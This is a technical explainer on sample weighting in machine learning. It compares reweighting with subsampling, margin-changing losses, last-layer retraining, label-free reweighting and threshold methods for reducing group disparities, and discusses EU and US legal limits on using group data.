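A larger network can do worse on a small cell even with the same weights. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by training networks of different widths on CelebA, with equal total weight on every cell. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wide networks with no training errors had a worst-group test error above 60%, although their average error was lower.

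One explanation is that training favours solutions that require less memorisation. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 bird photographs, the background matches the bird in 900, and the bird's visible features identify it correctly in 800. Training favours relying on the background, because the network then has to memorise only 100 exceptions instead of 200. The network then fails on new photographs of birds in unusual places, even though it classified all such training photographs correctly.

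Unlike weighting, removing records changes these counts. If the developer keeps only 100 of the 900 matching photographs, relying on the background still requires 100 exceptions, while relying on the bird requires only 40.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a linear model with many noise features. In simulations, larger models did worse on the small groups only if the groups were very unequal in size and the spurious feature was more informative than the relevant one. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better.

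### What limits the parameters, and for how long

In the two-record example, holding the slope at 2 keeps the boundary at −0.60. An L2 penalty limits the slope by increasing the loss as the slope gets steeper, and early stopping ends training before the slope has grown. Both preserve part of the weights' effect on the final classifier.

The drawback is that a weight no longer has a fixed effect. For an ideal model, a weight of 8 on positives always lowers the threshold to 1/9. For an overparameterised network, the effect also depends on the penalty's strength and the number of epochs. Byrd and Lipton ask how a developer could choose these settings in a principled way. In practice, developers try several and compare them on validation data, which must include cell labels.

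### Losses that change the margins

A different solution is to change the loss so that the effect lasts even when the network fits every record. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) analyse such losses in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*. Write $m$ for a record's margin, which is its log-odds for a positive record and minus its log-odds for a negative one. Their loss for one record is

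$$\omega\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\iota-\Delta m}\big),$$

where the developer can choose $\omega$, $\iota$ and $\Delta$ separately for each cell. Here $\omega$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota$ shifts the margin and $\Delta$ scales it.

For a large margin, the loss is approximately $\omega e^{\iota}e^{-\Delta m}$. The shift $\iota$ has the same effect as a weight of $e^\iota$, so its effect fades in the same way. The factor $\Delta$ multiplies the margin, and its effect does not fade. In the two-record example, if $\Delta$ is ½ for the positive record and 1 for the negative one, the positive record needs twice the margin to reach the same loss. The boundary then settles at −1/3, twice as far from the positive record as from the negative one.

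At the start of training, however, a $\Delta$ of ½ halves the gradient of the records it is meant to protect. Kini and colleagues therefore add a shift $\iota$, which counteracts this early on. They report that their loss, combined with group DRO, improved on earlier methods in both the equal opportunity gap and the error in the worst cell.

Wang and colleagues keep ordinary weights but change how fast the loss falls. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin $m$ grows, while their loss shrinks like $1/m^\alpha$. Doubling all margins then divides every loss by the same factor (2 when $\alpha=1$), so the balance between records stays the same however steep the slope becomes. In the two-record example with $\alpha=1$, a weight of 8 makes the positive record's margin $\sqrt[3]{8}=2$ times the other one, and the boundary again settles at −1/3.

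The cube root means that the weights have to be larger than usual. In a simplified model with one class $\tau$ times as common as the other, Wang and colleagues prove that a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the rarer class gives a low error, whereas the usual weight would be $\tau$. They tested the idea on 2% of the CelebA training data. Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each cell was:

| Training | Weights | Logistic-type loss | New loss |
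|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every record | None | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Until the network fits every record | Usual | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Until the network fits every record | Squared | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Early stopping | Usual | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Early stopping | Squared | 85.1% | 85.9% |

This disproves the general claim that weights cannot affect an interpolating model. But training with the usual weighted loss and early stopping was still more accurate than training with the new loss and no early stopping. After tuning, the new loss without early stopping reached a worst-group accuracy of only 53.3%, compared with 43.1% for the usual weighted loss and 72.1% for training on a subset with equal cells.

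### Balanced subsampling

Balanced subsampling discards records at random until every cell is as small as the smallest one. This can remove the records that determine the maximum-margin boundary, which positive weights cannot do. Suppose the two-record example had another negative at $x=-3$. Deleting the negative at $x=-1$ would move the final boundary from 0 to −1, but if that record were kept with a tiny positive weight, the boundary would still eventually converge to 0.

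On CelebA, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the data with sample weights. The average error was about 11% for both.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on four datasets. Their version of reweighting draws records from each cell equally often.

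| Method | Average worst-group accuracy | Drop with weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 9.4 points | 39 |
| Reweighting | 78.4% | 12 points | 33 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 10.3 points | 39 |
| Balanced subsampling | 78.8% | 1.5 points | 5 |

Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting and subsampling performed about equally well when each was carefully tuned. Without early stopping or a strong regularization penalty, reweighting lost most of its advantage over ordinary training, while subsampling kept almost all of its advantage. They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because training is much faster.

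Group DRO's higher average comes mainly from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0%, compared with about 69% for the two balancing methods. All the methods also needed validation data with cell labels. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 points for subsampling and 17 for reweighting.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier combines the features that the earlier layers have computed. A network that relies on backgrounds might still have learned to recognise birds and simply give that information too little influence in the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey:

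| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even a network trained without images of waterbirds on land could recognise the birds once the misleading backgrounds were removed. The networks' earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, probably helped.

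Kirichenko and colleagues therefore freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on a small dataset with equal numbers from each cell. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression and takes minutes. Because the data are already balanced, the method doesn't depend on weights that can lose their effect. The records should be new to the network, since reusing training records worked considerably less well. One likely reason is that the network has already memorised the training records that break the spurious pattern, so its features make the pattern look more reliable than it is.

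Retraining cannot recover information that the earlier layers never learned. In a harder test, each image paired a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network's features no longer contained enough information to tell cars from trucks reliably.

### Language models and medical images

Weights can still matter when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a specific task, because they usually do so for only a few epochs. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, compared with the usual three or four epochs of training.

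Idrissi and colleagues included a task on detecting toxic comments, with cells defined by whether a comment mentioned an identity such as a religion, race or sex. Reweighting raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 72.0%, and the best model trained for three epochs. Current language models are much larger and can memorise more, but short fine-tuning gives them fewer chances to do so. The BERT results alone don't show whether model size or the length of fine-tuning matters more.

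Medical images have strong spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal markers specific to each hospital. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

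*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can reduce the error on new data that resemble the training data. A developer who chooses a model by its average test error may therefore select one that relies on the spurious feature. *LiLAW* (2025) adjusts each record's weight during training, based on the model's confidence and its disagreement with the label, without using group labels. It reports smaller gaps between groups on Adult, but the method can help a disadvantaged group only if that group's records are harder for the model to classify. An interpolating network eventually fits all its training records, so weights based on difficulty are informative mainly before that point.

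## When group labels are missing or legally restricted

Most of the weighting methods described so far need a group label for everyone in the training data, but not for the people the trained model is later used to assess. A bank could ask past borrowers about their ethnicity in a one-off survey, compute the weights, and train a model that never takes ethnicity as an input. New applicants would not have to state their ethnicity, and loan officers would not know it.

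Data protection law and some lending rules limit whether a bank may hold the group attribute at all, even for training. Discrimination law mainly concerns how the bank treats applicants. A model without the group as an input gives the same decision to everyone with the same features, which helps the bank defend against a discrimination claim. But the weights still lower the threshold for people whose features are common in the disadvantaged group.

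### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer who weights by sex needs only an ordinary legal basis.

The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for correcting bias, in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for credit scoring and recruitment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

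- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- The organisation limits re-use, controls access and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

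Sample weights complicate the deletion rule, because they can reveal the attribute. In the 200-person population from the background section, reweighing gives positives a weight of 0.7 in group A and 1.75 in group B, so anyone who sees a record's label and weight can tell the person's group. A developer who deletes the ethnicity column but keeps the weights has probably not deleted the sensitive data, and sending the weighted file to a contractor may break the rule on sharing it with other parties. After deletion, the developer also has to collect the attribute again to retrain the model or check it a year later.

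Article 4a already applies, but the duty to look for and correct bias in high-risk systems starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union brought the permission forward so that providers could prepare. For everyone else, Article 4a permits bias correction but does not require it.

IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, a commentary on the original exception, argues that lawmakers probably did not mean it to cover every bias, such as one linked to trade union membership. Permission to process the data does not make the resulting decisions lawful. *Processing special categories of personal data* (2026) asks whether the original exception counts as positive action, the EU term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group.

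### Collecting group data in US lending

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a guide from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, lists exceptions such as self-tests, in which lenders check their own compliance.

Mortgages are the main exception. The CFPB (2017), the federal regulator of consumer lending, explained that creditors must collect this information for certain home loans. Credit card companies may not ask for it. Small-business lending will follow, with a CFPB compliance date of 1 January 2028.

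A lender that has group labels may not be allowed to train on them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a creditor may not consider race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it.

A rule of April 2026 further weakened the legal position of weights. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effects on a group. The rule also states that the Act does not recognise such disparate-impact liability. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define special purpose credit programmes, which serve disadvantaged applicants. These programmes had been another lawful reason to ask about group membership.

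The CFPB's Regulation B rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair lending organisations and consultancies filed the first in Washington in May, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The second was filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), writing for an organisation that represents the plaintiffs.

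Kamiran and Calders argued in 2011 that anti-discrimination laws, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, make it illegal to train an ordinary classifier on historical data that contain discrimination. Under the 2026 rule, that argument no longer applies to the Act unless the lender intends to discriminate.

### Whether group-based weights are disparate treatment

Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. US law does not settle whether using training weights based on race or sex counts as disparate treatment.

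The best legal argument against weighting by race is that two past borrowers with identical records can count differently in training only because of their race, and the developer does this to change who gets a loan. Regulation B's definition of a credit transaction includes "standards of creditworthiness", and weights change those standards. If the model takes race as an input, the weights amount to separate cut-offs for each race. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bans different cut-off scores by race or sex.

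Methods that use the group only in training, and not as a model input, can still lead to unequal treatment. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) studied such methods in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* In their simulated hiring data, past employers had hired on work experience alone, and hair length was a proxy for sex. The fairness constraint made the model reward long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. Cell weights can have the same effect.

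The best counterargument is that no applicant is entitled to the unweighted model. Ordinary training is also a choice, since it gives each group influence in proportion to its number of records, and developers routinely choose features, samples and loss functions. If the model doesn't use group as an input, the final rule is the same for everyone, and the developer fixes it before anyone applies. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion test because of the racial pattern in its results, but also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

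That argument is plausible if the model doesn't take the group as an input, but weak if it does. It is also stronger in employment than in lending, because employers can still point to a duty to avoid disparate impact. The CFPB says lenders have no such duty under the Act, and Regulation B's ban on considering race is very broad.

### Groups recorded or inferred with error

An organisation that cannot ask people for their group may infer it, for example from surnames and addresses. Even random errors in the inferred groups make the weights much less effective at reducing disparities.

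Suppose the records for the 200-person population put 20% of each group in the other group, regardless of label. Recorded group A then has 44 positives and 56 negatives, and recorded group B has 26 and 74. The gap between the recorded base rates, 44% and 26%, is 18 points instead of the true 30, so reweighing computes weights closer to 1. A fifth of each group also gets the weights meant for the other group.

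| True cell | Weight with correct groups | Average weight with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Group A, negative | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Group B, positive | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| Group B, negative | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The formula equalizes the weighted base rates of the recorded groups, but those of the true groups are 45% and 25%, so 20 of the original 30 points remain. Errors in the recorded groups weaken the correction twice, when the developer computes the weights and again when the developer applies them. Each step keeps about 60% of the effect, so the weights close only about a third of the gap.

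Methods that measure predictions are less vulnerable to errors in group labels. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* that random errors shrink the measured demographic parity gap to a constant fraction of the true gap, here 0.6. A developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points therefore needs a measured gap of at most 3. The researchers tested this with the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, after corrupting the sensitive attribute in COMPAS and other data. Ignoring the errors left gaps above the intended limit, while the tighter target brought them close to it.

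This correction requires estimating the error rates, and it assumes that the errors are unrelated to the predictions. Inference from addresses often violates that assumption. Suppose lenders reject more applicants from poor districts, whatever their race, and the developer infers race from the district. The inferred minority group then consists mostly of people from districts with many rejections, so the measured gap in rejection rates is larger than the true gap.

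*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) measured the error from using location as a proxy for race in mortgage applications. Assigning applicants to a racial group whenever their estimated probability of belonging to it passed a cut-off generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended strongly on the cut-off. Training weights based on these assignments would partly correct for district instead of race, and would miss minority applicants who live outside mostly minority districts.

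Inferring group labels does not avoid the legal restrictions either. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can count as special category data. In US lending, using an estimate of race to set weights arguably still means considering race.

### Raising the weights of high-loss records

Several methods use no group labels in training. They give more weight to records that the model fits badly, on the assumption that a disadvantaged group has higher losses.

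Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) proposed one in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their concern was that people leave a service that works badly for them, which shrinks their share of future training data and makes the service worse still. The method gives record $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0),$$

where $\ell_i$ is its loss and $\eta$ is a cut-off. If $\eta$ is 0.5, records with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 get weights in the ratio 0 : 0.1 : 1. The cut-off depends on the developer's guess about the size of the smallest group.

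These weights come from minimising the worst loss over many possible reweightings of the data. One of those reweightings counts only the members of a given group, so limiting the worst loss also limits that group's loss, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. The method can be too cautious because it also protects every other set of records the same size as the group, including arbitrary collections of hard cases. In a test of text autocompletion, it made users from the minority group more satisfied with the system.

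Adversarially reweighted learning, from Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, replaces the cut-off with a second model. This adversary gives each record a positive number $g_i$ based on its features and label, and the record's weight is

$$w_i = 1 + \frac{N g_i}{\sum_j g_j}.$$

Training alternates between the main model, which changes its parameters to lower the weighted loss, and the adversary, which changes the weights to raise it. Every record keeps a weight of at least 1. Because the adversary is a simple linear model, it cannot single out individual records and has to raise the weights of whole regions, such as positively labeled people with little education. The method can therefore find a disadvantaged group only if its members have similarities in their features and labels.

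On Adult, the method raised the area under the ROC curve for the worst-off group from 0.867 to 0.881, while Hashimoto and colleagues' method lowered it. On COMPAS, adversarial weights did not improve results for the worst-off group. Neither result shows whether the groups received positive decisions at similar rates.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest rule. It trains an ordinary network for a few epochs and collects the training records that the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network, giving all of those records the same larger weight. The first training has to stop early because a network that fits every record leaves no errors to collect.

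The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training and group DRO, which uses group labels for every training record. CivilComments is a dataset of toxic comments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

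On average, Just Train Twice closed three-quarters of the gap between the other two methods. It works well here because examples in the disadvantaged cells break an obvious pattern, so a network stopped early in training misclassifies many of them. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. Liu and colleagues also used validation data with group labels to choose the stopping time and the weight, so the method still requires some group labels, though fewer.

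### LiLAW

*LiLAW* calculates each record's weight from two numbers: $s$, the model's score for the recorded label, and $m$, its highest score for any label. If the two are equal, the model agrees with the label. If $s$ is low and $m$ is high, the model confidently disagrees. The weight is the sum of three terms:

$$w = \sigma(\alpha s - m) + \sigma(m - \beta s) + e^{-(\delta s - m)^2/2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into probabilities. The terms mainly respond to easy, hard and moderate records, in that order. After each training batch, the method adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ to reduce the weighted loss on a batch of validation records.

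The three settings determine which records matter most. Take an easy record with $s = m = 0.95$ and a hard one with $s = 0.05$ and $m = 0.95$:

| $\alpha$, $\delta$, $\beta$ | Weight, easy record | Weight, hard record |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2 | 1.28 | 1.90 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.01 | 1.72 |

The hard record counts about 1.5 times as much as the easy one with the first settings, and less than the easy one with the second. The method can therefore increase or reduce the influence of suspicious records, and it does not need clean validation labels.

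The validation step minimises loss without using groups, so the improved fairness on the Adult dataset is a by-product. Most of the evidence for the method concerns accuracy on images with noisy labels.

### High loss from wrong labels

A record can have a high loss because the model performs poorly on that person's group or because the label is wrong, and the loss alone cannot distinguish the two. Wrong labels often produce the highest losses, because the model may confidently predict the true label. With $\eta = 0.5$, Hashimoto and colleagues' rule gives a weight of 0.7 to a correctly labeled positive case with a score of 0.3, and a weight of 4.1 to a negative case mislabeled as positive with a score of 0.01.

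The same problem can be severe in Just Train Twice. Suppose that a large group has 900 records, 5% of them with wrong labels, and that the first model predicts the true label for all of them. A small group has 100 records, all correctly labelled, and the model misclassifies 30 of them. The method selects 75 records to upweight, 45 of which are mislabelled. With a weight of 20, those 45 count as 900 records, while the correctly labelled records in the large group count as 855, so more than half of the large group's total weight is on wrong labels.

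Adversarially reweighted learning resists random label errors better because a linear adversary cannot pick out scattered records, but it is still vulnerable to label bias. If past managers rated qualified women as unqualified, a model that scores women and men by the same features will have high losses on those women. The adversary can detect this pattern and raise their weights, which trains the model to repeat the managers' mistakes.

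*LiLAW* includes a proof that its weights can help separate clean labels from wrong ones, assuming the noise is limited. But two records with the same values of $s$ and $m$ always get the same weight, even if one has a mistyped label and the other comes from a poorly served group. Human reviewers could check the records with the highest losses before training, although this is expensive for large datasets.

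### Why these methods cannot target a named measure

Demographic parity depends on group membership, but these methods use only losses. A perfect classifier for the 200-person population would still have a 30-point gap, but Just Train Twice would find no errors to reweight, and the other methods would have no high losses to reduce.

A developer also cannot choose between error rates. The classifier in the background section makes 10 false negatives and 10 false positives in group A, and 8 of each in group B. Suppose that Just Train Twice gives all 36 errors a weight of 5. The average weight in group A is then 1.8 for both positives and negatives, while in group B it is 2.6 for positives and 1.4 for negatives. If the features identify the groups, these averages suggest a threshold that stays at 0.50 in group A and falls to 0.35 in group B. Group B would then get more positive predictions,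 and the weights would be the same whether those predictions lead to loans, which would help the group, or to detention, which would harm it.

The developer also needs group labels for some test records to check whether a particular gap has closed. Testing requires far fewer labels than training, which makes it easier to argue that processing them is strictly necessary under Article 4a. For US lenders outside the mortgage market, a self-test may be the only practical way to get these labels.

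## How weighting differs from changing the data, the model or the threshold

A developer can also reduce a gap by editing the training data, altering the training procedure or moving the finished model's cut-offs. These approaches differ in what they require and in how easily someone can check or reverse them later.

| Approach | What it alters | Group needed for each new person | How to reverse it | What an auditor needs |
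|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell weights | Influence of each record | No | Retrain without the weights | Cell counts |
| Deleting the attribute | One input | No | Retrain with the attribute | List of inputs |
| Relabelling | Recorded labels | No | Restore the old labels and retrain | Both sets of labels |
| Resampling | Number of copies of each record | No | Retrain on the original records | List of the records drawn |
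| Synthetic records | Size of the dataset | No | Remove the invented records and retrain | A mark on each invented record |
| Editing features | Values of the inputs | Usually | Restore the old values and retrain | Both sets of values |
| Fairness penalty or adversary | Training objective | No | Retrain without it | Training code and settings |
| Group-specific thresholds | Cut-offs on the score | Yes | Restore the single cut-off | The cut-offs |

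### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Deletion is the simplest change to the data, and proxies often defeat it. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on four datasets with and without the sensitive attribute and measured the gap in positive predictions:

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 points | 9.32 points |
| Census Income | 16.48 points | 16.65 points |
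| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 points | 38.07 points |
| Dutch census of 2001 | 34.91 points | 17.92 points |

On the Dutch data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a prestigious occupation, deleting the sex column halved the gap. The remaining features were probably weaker proxies for sex than those in the Census Income data. A developer can also delete the features most correlated with the sensitive attribute, but on Census Income this reduced accuracy along with the gap.

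Deleting the group attribute from a model's inputs cannot target a chosen fairness measure. It also limits what reweighting can do afterwards, because weights assigned by group and label can then affect the model's predictions only through inputs that act as proxies for the group.

### Relabelling

Relabelling changes recorded labels until the groups have equal base rates. In the version that Kamiran and Calders call massaging, a model trained on the original data first ranks the records. The developer then relabels the highest-ranked negatives in the disadvantaged group as positive, and the same number of the lowest-ranked positives in the other group as negative. If $G$ is the gap in base rates, the number of changes in each group is

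$$M = G\,\frac{n_A\,n_B}{N}.$$

In the 200-person population from the background section, $M$ is 0.3 × 100 × 100/200 = 15. Both groups then have 35 positives, the same balance that reweighing reaches with weights.

Massaging and weighting produce different scores, even when they lead to the same predictions. Take the version of this population in which everyone has a high or low test result. Massaging relabels the 15 positives in group A with a low result as negative, and 15 of the 16 negatives in group B with a high result as positive. A model trained on the new labels predicts positive for everyone with a high result, as a weighted model does. But it gives group B's members with a high result a score of 97%, while the weighted model gives them 65% and their true probability is 47%. The developer can recover the 47% from the weighted score by subtracting a known shift from the log-odds,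 but recovering it after massaging requires the old labels.

If the original labels were correct, massaging also makes the data wrong about particular people, for example by recording a borrower who defaulted as having repaid. If biased decisions produced the labels, some changes may correct real mistakes, but the ranking gives only a guess at which ones. Kamiran and Calders themselves call the method "rather intrusive". Weighting can also involve changing labels, as in Agarwal and colleagues' cost-based training, which flips a label whenever the required weight would be negative.

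### Resampling and noisy gradients

Resampling changes how many copies of each record the training set contains. Reweighing gives each of group B's 20 positives a weight of 1.75, while the equivalent uniform sampling draws 35 records from those 20 with replacement. Each record appears 1.75 times on average, but one may appear four times and another not at all, so the result depends on the draw. If the developer duplicates records before splitting the data, the same person can also appear in both the training and test sets, which inflates the measured accuracy. Weighting avoids this risk because it makes no copies.

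Weighting and resampling produce the same average gradient, and they lead to similar solutions when training uses every record at every step. Neural networks instead train on small random batches (stochastic gradient descent), and *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) showed that the noise in the gradient then differs between the two methods.

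Suppose a group makes up 10% of the records but should count as 60%, and each training step uses one record. With weights, a record from this group comes up in one step out of ten and pushes the parameters six times as hard. With resampling, one comes up in six steps out of ten and pushes with normal strength. If the group's records have a gradient of 1 and all others have a gradient of 0, the average push is 0.6 either way. Write $a$ for the target share and $f$ for the actual share. The variances are

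$$\text{weighting: } \frac{a^2}{f} - a^2 = 3.24, \qquad \text{resampling: } a - a^2 = 0.24.$$

The extra noise can drive training away from a good solution. In an example by An and colleagues, the loss has two low points, and the better one depends on the rare group. Near that point, each step multiplies the expected squared distance from it by $(1-\alpha a)^2 + \alpha^2 V$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $V$ is the variance. With a step size of 0.5, the factor is 1.30 for weighting and 0.55 for resampling. The weighted run therefore moves away from the better solution even if it starts close by, and in their simulation it ended at the worse one within a few steps. A step size of 0.1 lowers the weighting factor to 0.92. However, they prove that for simple losses with one parameter, weighted training can favour the worse solution even when the steps are small.

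Fairness weights are often much smaller than 6. For group B's positives, with a weight of 1.75, the same formulas give variances of 0.28 and 0.14. The difference should matter mainly for very small cells, and it disappears for learners that process all the data at once.

An and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the Bank Marketing data, where about one client in nine accepted the offer. Over ten runs, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with weights and 0.928 with neither. If each run had the same five epochs, as seems likely, these results overstate the advantage of resampling. Duplicating positives until they match the negatives in number enlarges the dataset by about 80%, so the network would take many more training steps. The experiment balanced labels and did not measure gaps between groups.

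Papers do not always separate the two methods. For example, the "reweighting" of Idrissi and colleagues is resampling in the sense used here.

### Synthetic records and edited features

Fair-SMOTE creates new records by combining the features of similar people, rather than copying existing records, until every cell is as large as the biggest one. In the 200-person population, this adds 120 synthetic people to bring each cell to 80 records. Of these, 60 are positives in group B, which has only 20 real positives.

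Yu and colleagues compared Fair-SMOTE with weights that give every cell the same total influence, the variant of FairBalance described earlier. Both methods balance the cells in the same way, so the comparison comes close to isolating what the invented records add:

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | True positive rate gap | Average odds difference | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Equal cell weights | 81% | 8 points | 5 points | 1.3 |
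| Adult | Fair-SMOTE | 81% | 7 points | 5 points | 143 |
| COMPAS | Equal cell weights | 66% | 10 points | 7 points | 0.4 |
| COMPAS | Fair-SMOTE | 65% | 8 points | 9 points | 7.9 |

The synthetic records that Fair-SMOTE generates brought almost no benefit and made it much slower. On the Bank Marketing data, it took 358 seconds, compared with 1.1 for reweighing. These tests used logistic regression, and a more flexible model might gain more from varied examples because it can memorise a few heavily weighted records.

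Some methods delete records instead, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of 0. FairSituation, which Yu and colleagues tested, removes every training record whose prediction changes when the developer switches the person's sensitive attribute. Adding this step to Fair-SMOTE changed each of the two gaps on the Adult dataset by at most one point.

Feature editing changes the inputs. The disparate impact remover shifts each group's values towards a common distribution while preserving the order within each group. With a full correction, a woman and a man who each earn more than 70% of their own group end up with the same recorded income. A related method, learning fair representations, replaces the features with new ones designed to hide which group a person belongs to.

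A developer who trains a model on edited incomes must also edit the incomes of new applicants, which usually requires knowing each applicant's group. Weighting avoids this because the weights are used only in training. Edited features also make decisions harder to explain, since the income the model uses no longer matches the applicant's payslip.

### Whether a weighted dataset is still the same data

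Weighting adds a column of weights to the dataset but doesn't change anyone's recorded income, group or outcome. Deleting that column restores the original file. An auditor who checks the file against its sources will find no false entry.

Reweighing changes the population that the data represents. An estimate of the share of positives in group B from the reweighed data is 35% instead of 20%. A critic who regards duplicating rows as tampering has little reason to accept weights that have the same effect on the loss.

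In a dispute over whether records were falsified, it should matter more that reweighting leaves the entries unchanged than that it changes the totals. For someone who reads the model's scores as probabilities, the change in the training population matters more, and the developer has to disclose the weights.

### Penalties, adversaries and architectures

A fairness penalty adds a measure of the gap to the training loss. If $\bar s_A$ and $\bar s_B$ are the groups' average scores, a simple version is

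$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,(\bar s_A - \bar s_B)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can do something that no weight can: push a record away from its own label. Suppose the average scores in the 200-person population differ by 0.3, with group A's higher. A positive record in group A with a score of 0.8 pulls its log-odds up with a strength of 0.2/200 = 0.001. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty pushes them down with a strength of 2 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2/100 = 0.0019, so the net effect lowers the score of a correctly labelled positive. A weight could only reduce the upward pull to zero.

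The formula uses average scores because the gap in yes-or-no predictions has no useful gradient. Zeng and colleagues note that many fairness measures have this problem or are not convex, which makes training on large datasets difficult. The developer also has to try several values of $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ doesn't directly set the size of the gap.

Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second model that predicts each person's group from the classifier's predictions. The classifier learns to predict the label accurately while making the group hard to predict. In adversarially reweighted learning, by contrast, the second model sets weights and has no access to the groups. Zeng and colleagues warn that training can be unstable because the two models have opposing objectives. Repeated runs may then produce different classifiers, which makes the result harder for an auditor to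 reproduce.

Other methods change the network, for example by encoding the attribute explicitly to control its effect or by switching off neurons related to it. These methods work only for neural networks, whereas the same four cell weights work with any learning algorithm that accepts weights.

### Group-specific thresholds

Changing the threshold does not alter the trained model. A bank could approve applicants with a score above 0.65 in group A and above 0.32 in group B, which are the cut-offs that reweighing implies for an ideal model in the 200-person population. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves more generally that, for many fairness measures and any utility function of the decision-maker, the best trade-offs are group-specific threshold rules on the true probability, whichever stage of development the correction takes place in. For some measures, the best rule can set an upper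 limit, so that it accepts people with lower probabilities ahead of people with higher ones.

Thresholds are easier to change than training weights. The developer needs only the model's scores and a set of labelled records with known groups, so the method works even for a model bought from a supplier. If the fairness target changes, the developer can run a quick search for new thresholds instead of retraining the model.

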